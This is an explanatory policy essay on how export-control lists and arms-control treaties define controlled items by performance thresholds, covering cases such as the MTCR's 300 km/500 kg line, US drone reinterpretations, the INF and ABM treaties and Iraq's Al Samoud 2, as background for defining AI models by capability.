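# Performance parameters as definitions of controlled items in export control and arms control, and their use for AI models

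## What are control lists, and in what ways can they define an item?

Export control laws require exporters to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Arms control agreements commit states to limit their weapons or give them up. Both usually identify the items they cover with a control list, which is a list of items that nobody may export or possess without permission, or in some cases at all.

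Some entries on these lists name an item, such as sarin. Others use a number. For example, a drone may need a licence only if it can stay in the air for longer than a set time. Flight time is then a performance parameter, a measurable property that decides whether the list covers an item, and the set time is the threshold. Drafters also use other methods, and each fails in a different way. Any government that wants to control AI models by what they can do has to write the same kind of definition.

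### Four informal groups and one treaty

Most of the lists come from four informal groups of states. The oldest, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), began with meetings in London in 1975, a year after a state that was not a recognised nuclear power exploded a nuclear device. Its 48 governments include China and Russia. They describe how the group works in a paper that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulates, most recently as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The group's guidelines are not legally binding and come with two lists. The Trigger List covers reactors, enrichment plants and other items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. Exporting any of them triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of inspections, in the receiving country. The Dual-Use List covers items with both civil and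 nuclear uses.

The Australia Group, which turned 40 in 2025, deals with chemical and biological weapons. The Australia Group (2026) counted 42 countries and the European Union at its June plenary. Members license exports of 89 precursors, which are chemicals used to make chemical weapons. They also control pathogens, biological agents and dual-use equipment, according to the Australia Group's *Activities* page. Joining creates no legal obligations, according to its *Introduction*.

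Seven industrialised countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 1992 they and their partners extended it to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. The MTCR now has 35 partners and calls itself an informal political understanding. It has no secretariat and no means of checking compliance. Its control list, the Annex, puts the most dangerous items in Category I, and partners start from a strong presumption that they will refuse to export these. The guidelines absolutely forbid only the export of factories for Category I items.

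The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and the dual-use goods that help to make them. It replaced COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western states restricted trade with the East, and began work in 1996. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page lists 42 members, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. All of them must agree before a list changes. China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement or the MTCR. The secretariat describes the Arrangement's decisions as politically binding and says the dual-use list has more than 1,000 items. A separate Munitions List has 22 categories of military equipment.

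The fifth body of rules, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), differs legally from the first four because it is a treaty. It has been in force since 1997, and its 193 parties have accepted legal duties. According to Rautenbach and Kumar's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, parties must destroy any chemical weapons they hold, declare certain industrial chemicals, and pass national laws, including criminal penalties, that bind people and companies on their territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, reports that Israel has signed but not ratified it, and that North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan have done neither (OPCW, 2025).

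The CWC also has lists, three "schedules" of named chemicals. Rautenbach and Kumar note that the schedules exist for verification and do not define "chemical weapon". That definition is in an article of the treaty and depends on a chemical's intended purpose.

### From a regime's text to national law

The four informal groups cannot make law, so their members' agreements bind exporters only once a government or the EU writes them into its own legislation. Wassenaar's dual-use list, for example, covers civil drones in entry 9.A.12, under its ninth category, aerospace and propulsion. The entry uses endurance, the time a drone can stay in the air, to define which drones it covers.

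In the EU, the European Commission copies the agreed changes into Annex I of the dual-use regulation, where the drone entry becomes 9A012. It signed one such update, the *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025), on 8 September 2025. The update was published in the Official Journal on 14 November and took effect the next day, binding exporters in every member state without national legislation. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), it drew on Wassenaar's list of 5 December 2024, the NSG's dual-use guidelines of July 2024 and the MTCR Annex of 14 March 2024. Wassenaar's changes therefore took about eleven months to gain legal force in the EU, and the missile changes took twenty. Wassenaar's members agreed further revisions at their next plenary, which ended less than three weeks after the update took effect.

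The United Kingdom has kept the EU's numbering. Its dual-use entries are in an inherited EU regulation that ministers amend by statutory instrument, except in Northern Ireland, where the current EU regulation applies. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) compiles the UK's control lists in one document, with a code letter beneath each entry of international origin: W for Wassenaar, M for the MTCR, A for the Australia Group, C for the CWC, and N or T for the NSG's two lists. The compilation has no legal force, so an exporter in a dispute has to rely on the legislation.

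In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the dual-use list and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The drones' ECCN is again 9A012, but the US text has started to differ from the shared one. In January 2026, BIS's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* let commercial drones with an endurance of less than one hour go to most Wassenaar members without a licence, on the ground that foreign sellers offer them widely. *Export controls eased on civil drones* (2026), by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, identifies the paragraph concerned as 9A012.a.1. On 14 August, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026), BIS raised the endurance threshold for national security controls on certain drones from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped a second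 parameter, tolerance of wind gusts.

The United States appears to have made this decision on its own, not through Wassenaar. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes among the revised entries and does not mention drones, though it gives only examples. The arrangement does not forbid such a step, and its founding text leaves each state to decide alone whether to allow a given export. A drone with two hours of endurance may therefore need a licence in one member state but not in another, even though both states started from the same Wassenaar wording.

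Control lists also influence states that never joined the groups that negotiated them. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), speaking as head of Wassenaar's secretariat, offered its lists to any country as a template, and the Australia Group reports that many non-members already use its lists in their own systems. A definition, good or bad, can thus spread well beyond the group that negotiated it.

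### Six ways to define an item

The six main ways to define an item on a control list differ in what an official must find out before deciding that a rule covers it.

| Technique | What an official must find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named item | Whether this is the listed thing | Sarin, in Schedule 1 of the CWC |
| Performance threshold | Whether a measured property reaches the number | A rocket that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, in the MTCR's Category I |
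| Design intent | What its makers developed it for | "Smooth-bore weapons specially designed for military use", in the UK Military List |
| Biological function | What it does to or in a living thing | Riot control agents in the UK Military List: substances that rapidly cause irritation or disabling effects in people, which soon pass |
| Intended purpose | What its holder or buyer means to do with it | Any toxic chemical under the CWC, unless its holder intends it for permitted purposes, in fitting types and quantities |
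| Decision about one item | Whether the authority has given notice | A letter in which BIS tells one company that a named product or customer needs a licence |

A definition by name is the easiest to apply, since a laboratory can establish whether a drum contains sarin. It is also the easiest to evade, because a chemist can make a similar compound that is not on the list. A threshold covers products invented after it was written, provided that the chosen property still tracks the danger. A threshold also helps when the civil and military versions of an item are nearly the same. The MTCR states that the technology in a space launcher is virtually identical to that in a ballistic missile, and its range-and-payload threshold covers both.

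Whether an item meets a definition based on design intent depends on its history. Two bolts may be physically alike, and only the drawings or the development contract will show that one was designed for a missile. Purpose is even harder to inspect, so rules that depend on it usually require documents. When a CWC party sends a Schedule 3 chemical (the least restricted class) to a state outside the treaty, that state must certify that the chemical will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be transferred again. It must also list the types and quantities, the end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users. The certificate can be false, but investigators can check what it claims.

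Unlike a control list, an individual decision needs no general definition, and an official can make it in days by writing to one company. But other companies cannot read the letter and work out whether their own products will be controlled next.

Control lists mix these techniques, often in a single entry. ML1, the first entry of the UK Military List, covers smooth-bore weapons with a calibre below 20 mm (a measurement) that are either "specially designed for military use" (design intent) or fully automatic (a technical feature). It exempts weapons made before 1938, and guns specially designed for tranquillising animals or for seismic testing. The NSG uses different techniques for its two lists. Its members regard the Trigger List as illustrative and decide doubtful cases by whether the item was especially designed or prepared for nuclear work. They call the Dual-Use List definitive and word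 its entries narrowly and in technical detail, because a machine used in thousands of ordinary factories has no nuclear design history to identify it by.

Governments can also control unlisted items because of their purpose. MTCR partners agreed in 2003, and NSG members in 2004, that each of them must be able to control an unlisted item that may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or their delivery. Officials call these "catch-all" controls.

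### Over-coverage and under-coverage

A definition can be wrong in two ways. Over-coverage means that it includes items that do not pose the danger the rule was meant to address, and under-coverage means that it leaves out items that do.

Suppose a government wants to keep military drones out of hostile hands and requires a licence for any drone that can fly for 30 minutes. A surveying company's drone that flies for 40 minutes now needs a licence, although a foreign customer could buy an equivalent elsewhere. This is over-coverage, which leads to lost sales and takes up officials' time. A drone that flies for 20 minutes and can drop a grenade needs no licence, which is under-coverage. If the government raises the threshold to three hours, the surveying company no longer needs a licence, but neither does the maker of an armed drone that flies for two hours. No threshold removes both errors,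 because endurance is only a proxy for the military uses that worry the government. BIS seems to have accepted this in August 2026. It kept controls on military end uses and end users for drones below its new three-hour threshold, to cover some of the drones that the threshold misses.

Under-coverage has had serious consequences. Until 1992 the NSG had only its Trigger List. In the early 1990s its members learned that a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had bought dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and had used them to build Trigger List items for a secret weapons programme. The members do not name the country, but the description fits Iraq. They responded by creating the Dual-Use List. Over-coverage rarely causes a scandal like this, which may be why it tends to last longer.

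### The terms needed for AI models

At least one of these groups, the Australia Group, has discussed AI. Its members noted both benefits and risks at their June 2026 plenary, but the chair announced no control on AI.

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers called weights. These are set by a training procedure, which adjusts them repeatedly using large amounts of data until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, so exporting it may amount to sending a file.

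Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. Because the totals are so large, people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Training compute is a total, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, in operations per second. Training compute also measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do, much as the weight of a rocket's fuel differs from its range.

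For an AI model, the closest equivalent to measuring range is a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do under stated conditions. Testers might give a model a set of computer systems to break into and count how many it enters. The count depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most the model can do through prompts, tools or further training. Two teams can therefore test the same weights and accurately report different scores.

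## How does the missile regime's line of 300 km and 500 kg work?

A missile's range, like an AI model's test score, depends on the conditions under which it is measured. The same rocket flies farther with a light warhead than with a heavy one, and a drone on a one-way flight can go twice as far as one that has to return. The MTCR's Annex therefore has to set the conditions under which officials determine range and payload, as well as the 300 km and 500 kg thresholds.

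### Two items and two categories

Item 1 of the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) covers complete systems that can deliver "at least a 500 kg 'payload' to a 'range' of at least 300 km". Item 19 covers much of what Item 1 leaves out.

| Entry | What it covers | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A.1 | Complete rocket systems that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, including ballistic missiles, space launchers and sounding rockets (which carry research instruments) | I |
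| 1.A.2 | Complete unmanned aircraft that can do the same, including cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones | I |
| 19.A.1 and 19.A.2 | Rockets and unmanned aircraft outside Item 1 with a range of at least 300 km, whatever they carry | II |
| 19.A.3 | Other unmanned aircraft that can navigate by themselves or fly beyond the operator's sight, and that have, or can by design take, an aerosol sprayer holding more than 20 litres | II |

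The category decides how a government handles an export application. MTCR (2017), a US government handbook for export officials, reprints the regime's Guidelines in full. They set a strong presumption against Category I exports, whatever the purpose, and a partner may approve one "only on rare occasions". The partner must first get binding undertakings from the buyer's government and must itself take responsibility for the item's end use. Exports of factories for Category I items are banned outright "until further notice". Yet the same paragraph leaves each decision to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement", a phrase that later allowed the United States to change its policy without changing the text. For Category II, partners have more freedom to weigh each case.

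Item 2 extends Category I to major parts, such as guidance sets accurate to within 3.33% of the range, which is 10 km at a range of 300 km. It also covers rocket motors that are "usable in" Item 1 systems and have a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. A motor can be "usable in" these systems even if its maker intended it for something else. A system that contains a Category I part is also Category I, unless the part cannot be separated, removed or duplicated.

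### Why 500 kg and 300 km?

The usual explanation is that 500 kg was about the weight of a crude nuclear warhead and 300 km was far enough to matter in a small regional theatre of war. The Guidelines include no reasons for either number. The seven founding governments settled both in talks that Speier (1995) recounts in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. He worked on the regime at the US Defense Department, and his account covers late 1982 to 1987.

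Both halves of the explanation have indirect support. On weight, *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter of an older handbook hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, notes that a nuclear weapon has a substantial minimum weight because it needs a critical mass of nuclear material. On range, Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recalls in CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025) that the Soviet-designed Scud was the only widespread ballistic missile that met the criteria in 1987. He says the founders wanted above all to keep such missiles from Soviet client states. The drafters may therefore have considered the missiles they feared as well as warhead weights.

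This reasoning does not hold for chemical and biological weapons, because they have no critical mass. Their warheads fit on small rockets with ranges and payloads well below both numbers (Ozga, 1994). A lower payload threshold would have followed the original logic, but it would also have put many short-range battlefield weapons in the strictest category. When an MP asked about lowering the numbers in June 1990, a British minister replied that there were no plans to do so, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the UK Parliament.

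The partners left the line where it was and added other rules around it. The U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* sets out the new Guidelines that the United States applied from 7 January 1993. They extend the strong presumption of denial to any missile, "whether or not in the Annex", if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. By July 1994 the Annex also had Item 19, which was originally defined only by range. The sprayer entry in today's Annex uses neither range nor payload. It covers a small drone that can spread 25 litres of liquid, even if the drone cannot fly 50 km, and a crop-duster that can do the same job. Since 1993, 500 kg and 300 km have marked where the strictest treatment starts, and a government that wants to stop a smaller missile has to show something about the buyer's intentions.

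### What counts as range and payload

The Annex defines range as the maximum distance that a system can travel in stable flight, measured along the ground beneath its path. Under four technical notes, officials calculate range from the design's maximum capability with full tanks and ignore outside constraints, including operating restrictions and the reach of the radio link. For a rocket, they use the trajectory that gives the greatest range, in a standard atmosphere without wind. For an unmanned aircraft, they assume a one-way trip at the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude.

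Each note rules out a way of understating a system's range. Under the Annex, the range does not change if a maker half-fills the tanks for a demonstration flight, writes a 290 km limit into the manual, or describes a drone by the distance at which its operator can still control it. Range is also measured one way, so a drone that its owner only sends 200 km out and back has a range of at least 400 km.

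Payload is the total mass that a system can carry or deliver "that is not used to maintain flight". The Annex has separate lists of what counts toward that total for ballistic missiles, space launchers, sounding rockets, cruise missiles and other unmanned aircraft. Under the lists for ballistic missiles, the same bomb can result in different payloads. For example, a missile might carry a 450 kg bomb in a 100 kg shell. If the shell separates from the missile and re-enters the atmosphere by itself, it counts toward the payload, which is then 550 kg. If the shell is a fixed part of the missile's body, the payload is 450 kg plus any fittings that can be removed without damaging the structure. The second missile could still reach the 500 kg line, because the definition concerns what a missile *can* carry, so an official would have to find out whether it could take another 50 kg.

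### Trading range against payload

The Annex also instructs governments reviewing an application to "take account of the ability to trade off 'range' and 'payload'", but it gives no formula for doing so. According to the older handbook, this inherent capability may differ greatly from the maker's specifications.

China and the United States disagreed over whether the line applied to a missile's inherent capability. In August 1993 Washington imposed sanctions on China, and in October 1994 it agreed to lift them in return for a Chinese promise not to export ground-to-ground missiles of the MTCR's main class. According to the text kept by the Federation of American Scientists, China accepted the American view that the ban covered a missile that could generate enough energy to carry 500 kg for 300 km, whatever performance its maker had demonstrated or advertised.

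As a simplified example, suppose a maker advertises a single-stage missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 600 kg. On those figures the missile is on neither list, because 280 km is too short even for Item 19. To work out its range with a 500 kg payload, an official needs to know the mass of the empty missile and the speed at which exhaust leaves the engine. Say these are 900 kg and 2,300 metres per second.

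The calculation assumes a flat Earth with no air and a launch at 45 degrees. It also assumes that the engine burns all its propellant almost at once, so gravity does not slow the missile during the burn, that the advertised range is for full tanks, and that the missile stays stable with the lighter load. Under these assumptions, the range is v²/g, where v is the speed at the end of the burn and g is 9.81 m/s².

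1. To fly 280 km the missile needs a speed of √(9.81 × 280,000), or about 1,657 m/s.
2. The rocket equation says that v equals the exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of the starting mass divided by the final mass. The final mass is 900 + 600 = 1,500 kg, so the starting mass must be 1,500 × e^(1,657/2,300), or about 3,083 kg. The missile therefore holds about 1,583 kg of propellant.
3. With a 500 kg payload the final mass is 1,400 kg and the starting mass is 2,983 kg. The speed is 2,300 × ln(2,983/1,400), or about 1,740 m/s.
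4. The range is 1,740²/9.81, or about 309 km.

By this calculation, a missile whose brochure figures keep it off the list belongs in Category I. Allowing for 400 m/s of speed lost to gravity and air resistance at both payloads raises the calculated range slightly, to 313 km. The empty mass matters more. If the missile weighs 1,500 kg empty, the simple calculation gives almost exactly 300 km. A heavier missile falls short, because taking off 100 kg makes less difference to a heavy missile than to a light one. The maker may be the only party that knows the empty mass, so two governments with the same brochure could disagree in good faith about the result.

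The missile would also count as Category I under Item 2, whatever its range, if a buyer could take out or copy its motor. The motor in this example has a total impulse of 1,583 kg times 2,300 m/s, or about 3.6 million newton-seconds, more than three times the threshold for a Category I motor.

The handbook warns that the assessment may be harder for unmanned aircraft. A drone can swap payload for fuel only if it has room for the extra fuel, and its range also depends on its wings, engine and altitude.

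### How large drones came under a missile rule

The MTCR is meant to control ways of delivering weapons of mass destruction "other than manned aircraft". It therefore covers an unmanned aircraft with a 500 kg load but not a fighter jet that carries several tonnes of bombs. Converting a manned aircraft to fly without a pilot can bring it under Item 1, along with the software used for the conversion.

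The 1994 Annex already named reconnaissance drones in Item 1, so covering them required no reinterpretation. Military drones spread years after the agreement, and governments considered them covered, according to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. The range threshold barely distinguishes one of these aircraft from another, because a drone flying at only 150 km/h reaches 300 km in two hours and the Annex counts the whole flight in one direction. That leaves payload as the only test, and large surveillance drones that also carry missiles can easily lift 500 kg. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* lists General Atomics' Predator and Reaper and Northrop Grumman's Global Hawk among the aircraft that the later US policy was meant to help.

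The United States has sold some Category I drones despite the presumption of denial. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists France, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom, all MTCR partners, as buyers. The rule was a greater obstacle for other customers, some of whom bought elsewhere.

### Changing the reading instead of the text

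The United States first tried to change the rule itself. It gave its partners a white paper in 2017 and a formal proposal in March 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service, the proposal would have moved drones below a certain maximum speed into Category II. It included a method for measuring that speed and a definition of "cruise missile", so that slow cruise missiles would not be moved as well. The partners, which include Russia, decide by consensus, and they did not reach agreement, although US officials said they had repeatedly revised the text to meet objections.

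On 24 July 2020 the United States went ahead alone, announcing that it would treat a "carefully selected subset" of Category I drones, those that cannot exceed 800 km/h, as Category II. Ford (2020), the official responsible for the decision, defended it in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* as a national approach to applying the presumption of denial. BIS wrote the change into its licensing rules in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept it.

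A presidential memorandum of 3 January 2025 called for more flexible, case-by-case review of some Category I exports to partners with strong export controls. Unlike the 2020 policy, it covered military missiles and space launchers as well as drones, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Biden Administration Updates Policy Guidance for the Implementation of the Missile Technology* (2025). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) linked the memorandum to AUKUS, the defence pact with Australia and the United Kingdom.

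The memorandum still rules out exports of complete production facilities, which Crowell & Moring describes as those with everything needed to make a Category I system independently. The Annex defines "production facilities" more broadly, to include installations for a single phase of production, so the American exclusion appears to be narrower than the ban in the Guidelines.

The State Department announced the second step on 15 September 2025, saying it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, reports that the department told Congress the change would let it decide on sales faster and open new markets. Al-Monitor's *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that the change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100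 MQ-9 Reaper drones. In March 2025, under the old reading, the department had already approved a possible sale of MQ-9Bs to Qatar for an estimated $1.96 billion, according to *Major Arms Sales*, a list kept by DSCA, the Pentagon agency that runs such sales.

The 2020 policy replaced the shared test with another measurable one, while the 2025 drone policy sets no numerical threshold. Drones of any speed now go through a general review of arms sales, in which officials consider proliferation along with other matters.

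None of this altered the Annex. The 14 March 2024 version, which the EU's 2025 update still used, marks only Item 6.C.8 as changed, which covers a very strong alloy called maraging steel. The line also remains in American dual-use rules. The August 2026 BIS rule lifted controls on many short-endurance drones, but Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* explains that it kept the missile-technology controls on any drone with a range of at least 300 km and on any that can carry 500 kg that far.

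### Should one government reinterpret a shared definition?

Supporters of the American policy argue that the line covers the wrong aircraft. In its 2021 rule, BIS described the drones concerned as tools for surveillance and commercial work unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. Ford argued more broadly in New Paradigms Forum's *The Case for Reforming the Missile Technology Control Regime* that a regime built on very specific technical numbers becomes outdated quickly, and that this one was more than three decades old. In the CSIS discussion, Kari Bingen named China, Turkey and Iran as the leading exporters of armed drones, and Karako argued that American restraint had mainly encouraged new suppliers. He added that fighter aircraft face plenty of export restrictions, so a drone handled like a fighter would still be controlled.

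Critics worry that the drone exception will lead to others. Vann Van Diepen, who led US government work on the MTCR for many years, warned in 2018 that relaxed rules for drones could legitimise relaxed rules for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads, which armies also use more and more. He objected to the January 2025 memorandum too, and his article *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* lists four aspects of US policy, in place since September 1993, that the memorandum loosened. The memorandum extended the new flexibility to missiles, though only for selected partners. This supports his earlier warning but does not prove that the drone exception caused the change. Some supporters of relaxed rules would welcome the extension anyway, and CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls the 2025 changes insufficient.

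The direct danger from drones is less clear. Experts have warned for at least 25 years that a hostile state could turn drones into cruise missiles or use them to spread chemical or biological agents. But the Congressional Research Service notes that two RAND studies, from 2014 and 2018, played down the risk that drones would spread nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in this way. It also calls the effect of the speed test on proliferation unclear.

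The supporters have the stronger argument about aircraft. A slow drone that returns to base differs from a cruise missile, and the two thresholds chosen in the 1980s do not distinguish them. But the 2018 proposal would have fixed this while keeping one definition for everybody, including a common way to measure speed. The national version helps American exporters but leaves the other 34 partners with a text that the United States no longer applies as written. Any of them could now choose a different speed, or another property, and cite the same "sovereign judgement". The national version also weakens Washington's position with governments outside the regime. In 1994 the United States made China accept that a missile is judged by what its energy allows, not by its advertised range and payload. Such a demand is harder to repeat now that the United States has decided for itself which Category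 I aircraft the category should apply to.

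## How have arms-control treaties decided whether a weapon crosses a performance line?

A government applying the MTCR line decides only about its own exports, so it only has to satisfy itself about a missile's range and payload. A performance limit in an arms-control treaty applies to the other side's weapons, so two rivals have to agree on whether a weapon crosses the limit when only one of them has been able to examine it.

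Arms-control treaties can use the highest performance seen in a test, calculate what the design allows, or accept the figure the owner declares. The three values can differ for the same weapon. An owner can easily change what it declares and can choose how far to test, but it can't change what the engine and tanks allow without rebuilding the weapon.

### Range in the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. The drafters avoided having to measure existing missiles by listing them by name in the treaty, among them the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20 (Reagan Library, 1987). Each missile also counted as carrying the number of warheads listed for its type, whatever was actually on board.

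The treaty had a separate range rule for each class of new missile. A ballistic missile's range was the furthest distance to which its owner had tested it. A cruise missile's range was the distance it could cover in its "standard design mode" before its fuel ran out, measured along the Earth's surface. The text gives no reason for the difference, but a likely one is that a ballistic missile climbs high enough for the other side's radars to follow it to impact. A cruise missile flies low, and its owner can end a test flight before the fuel runs out.

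The rule for ballistic missiles required no access to the missile, but it let the owner decide the result by choosing how far to fly it. A missile that could fly 700 km but had never flown more than 490 km was outside the treaty. So was one that had flown 5,600 km once, even if it flew only 2,000 km every other time, because the rule counted its longest flight as its range.

Other clauses extended a single observation to a whole class. If one missile had a forbidden range, every missile of its type was treated as having it, and if one launcher had held or fired a ground-launched cruise missile, all launchers of its type counted as launchers for such missiles. An exception for testing let a party fire a naval or air-launched cruise missile from land without making it a ground-launched missile, provided it used a fixed launcher that served only for tests and looked different from launchers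 for ground-launched missiles. A party could therefore lawfully test a naval missile to a range of 2,000 km from such a launcher. If a similar missile later appeared on a truck, the two sides would have to argue about whether it was the same type.

The dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, which NATO calls the SSC-8, outlasted the treaty. The US State Department reported every year from 2014 to 2018 that Russia had broken the ban with a ground-launched cruise missile, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). In its 2016 report, the department applied the type rule and concluded that all missiles of that type, and all launchers of the type used to fire one, were illegal. Russia replied that the missile could fly no more than 480 km, though this figure comes from Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, and deserves some caution.

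If the figure is right, Russia was claiming a margin of 20 km, or 4% of the limit. Checking such a claim under the cruise-missile rule requires knowing how much fuel the missile holds and how fast its engine burns it. Neither can be measured by satellite, and the definition of range included no procedure for measuring them. The two governments still disagreed when the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

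### Iraq's Al Samoud 2

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 km. A monitoring plan that the Council approved later that year extended the ban to any delivery system capable of flying farther than that "regardless of payload", so a missile that exceeded 150 km only with a light warhead was still banned.

After UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and before they returned in November 2002, Iraq worked on two missiles, the liquid-fuelled Al Samoud 2 and the solid-fuelled Al Fatah. On 27 January 2003, Hans Blix, head of the inspection body UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that the Al Samoud 2 had flown up to 183 km and the Al Fatah up to 161 km, while Iraqi officials said the finished versions would stay under the 150 km limit (Blix, 2003, *An Update on Inspection*). The figures came from Iraq's own records,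 in which the Congressional Research Service (2003) counted 13 flights over the limit in 40 documented tests of the Al Samoud 2 and 8 in 33 of the Al Fatah.

Blix called the test flights significant but didn't treat them as decisive. On 10 and 11 February, a panel of experts from China, France, Germany, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States met in New York. Russia's nominee could not attend. The panel had four computer simulations that experts from four countries had run separately on Iraq's data (Blix 2003, *Text of Chief U.N. Inspector's Letter*). It agreed unanimously that both declared variants of the Al Samoud 2 could fly more than 150 km and that no further testing was needed. It asked for better data on the Al Fatah, but UNMOVIC had not obtained it when inspections stopped in March (UNMOVIC 2003).

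The same two missiles would have fared differently under the three ways of establishing performance:

| | Furthest test | What the design allows | What Iraq declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Samoud 2 | 183 km: forbidden | More than 150 km: forbidden | Under 150 km: permitted |
| Al Fatah | 161 km: forbidden | Not determined | 144 km: permitted |

The INF rule for ballistic missiles, applied with a 150 km limit, would have put both missiles over the limit. The inspectors instead used flights as evidence about the design. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) explains why. Near a limit, a test result may depend on the weather and other conditions, so experts have to use judgement. If a missile is still under development, its owner can also later change the payload, the fuel load or when the engine shuts off. Such questions hardly arose with Iraq's older missiles, the Scud-B and the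 Al Hussein, because they could fly about 300 and 600 km.

Iraq began destroying the Al Samoud 2 under UN supervision on 1 March. It had destroyed 61 missiles by 13 March, according to the IAEA (2003), and the work was unfinished when the inspectors withdrew. The finding held up well, even though the missile's longest flight was only 22% over the limit. The experts had Iraq's own engineering data, whereas the two INF parties never agreed on such data for the 9M729. The experts had also been nominated by governments that were bitterly divided over war with Iraq. But Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions, and few states would give foreign experts this much information and authority.

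### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against strategic missiles, the long-range missiles each country could fire at the other. It did not limit air-defence missiles, so each side had reason to fear that the other would secretly convert them into missile defences. The parties therefore promised not to give other missiles, launchers or radars the capability to counter strategic missiles, and not to test them "in an ABM mode", as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, summarises the rule. These promises covered both a system's capability and how it had been tested, but set no numerical threshold for either.

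American officials repeatedly questioned Soviet compliance in the ABM Treaty's first fifteen years. Most of the problems fell into grey areas, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), and the two governments worked out agreed statements on matters such as "testing in ABM mode".

The difficulty grew in the 1990s, as the United States developed theatre missile defences to stop shorter-range missiles such as the Scud. Russia feared that these defences could also stop its strategic missiles. In 1995, and again at Helsinki in March 1997, the two presidents agreed that such systems must not pose a "realistic threat" to the other side's strategic force, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents (1997). Two governments could apply this principle honestly and reach opposite answers.

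In September 1997 negotiators replaced it, for slower interceptors, with three numbers. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), a system counted as having no ABM capability, and as never tested in an ABM mode, if during its tests:

- the interceptor never flew faster than 3 km/s;
- the target missile never flew faster than 5 km/s;
- the target's range was no more than 3,500 km.

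The limits on the target's range and speed describe roughly the same missile. For the most efficient path over a round Earth without air, the launch speed v satisfies v² = 2gRs/(1 + s), where g is 9.81 m/s², R is the Earth's radius, and s is the sine of half the angle that the flight covers, seen from the Earth's centre. A range of 3,500 km needs about 5.2 km/s, and an intercontinental range of 10,000 km needs about 7.2 km/s. The speed limit also excludes a powerful missile fired almost straight up, which would come down fast but land nearby.

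The negotiators also defined speed relative to the rotating Earth and counted every space-based interceptor as faster than 3 km/s, which kept it out of the exemption. If a party had tested a missile "even once" against a ballistic target, the missile counted as an interceptor in all its launches, so the party could not relabel the missile's fast flights as something else.

The drafters thus turned a dispute about capability into one about test conditions, which the other side could more easily observe. A second statement, covering faster interceptors, kept the same limits on targets and banned space-based interceptors, but each government still had to decide for itself whether its faster systems complied with the treaty. The Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997) records that at Helsinki the presidents had at least declared, among other intentions, that neither side planned land-based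 interceptors faster than 5.5 km/s.

The numbers never took legal effect. They could do so only together with a memorandum that made four former Soviet states parties to the ABM Treaty. The Clinton administration agreed to send this memorandum to the Senate but never did, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

### 150 kilotons, heard from a distance

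The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, an explosion equal to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The limit applied to tests, so compliance did not depend on how large an explosion a warhead could produce. Either side could keep a one-megaton bomb as long as it never tested one at full power.

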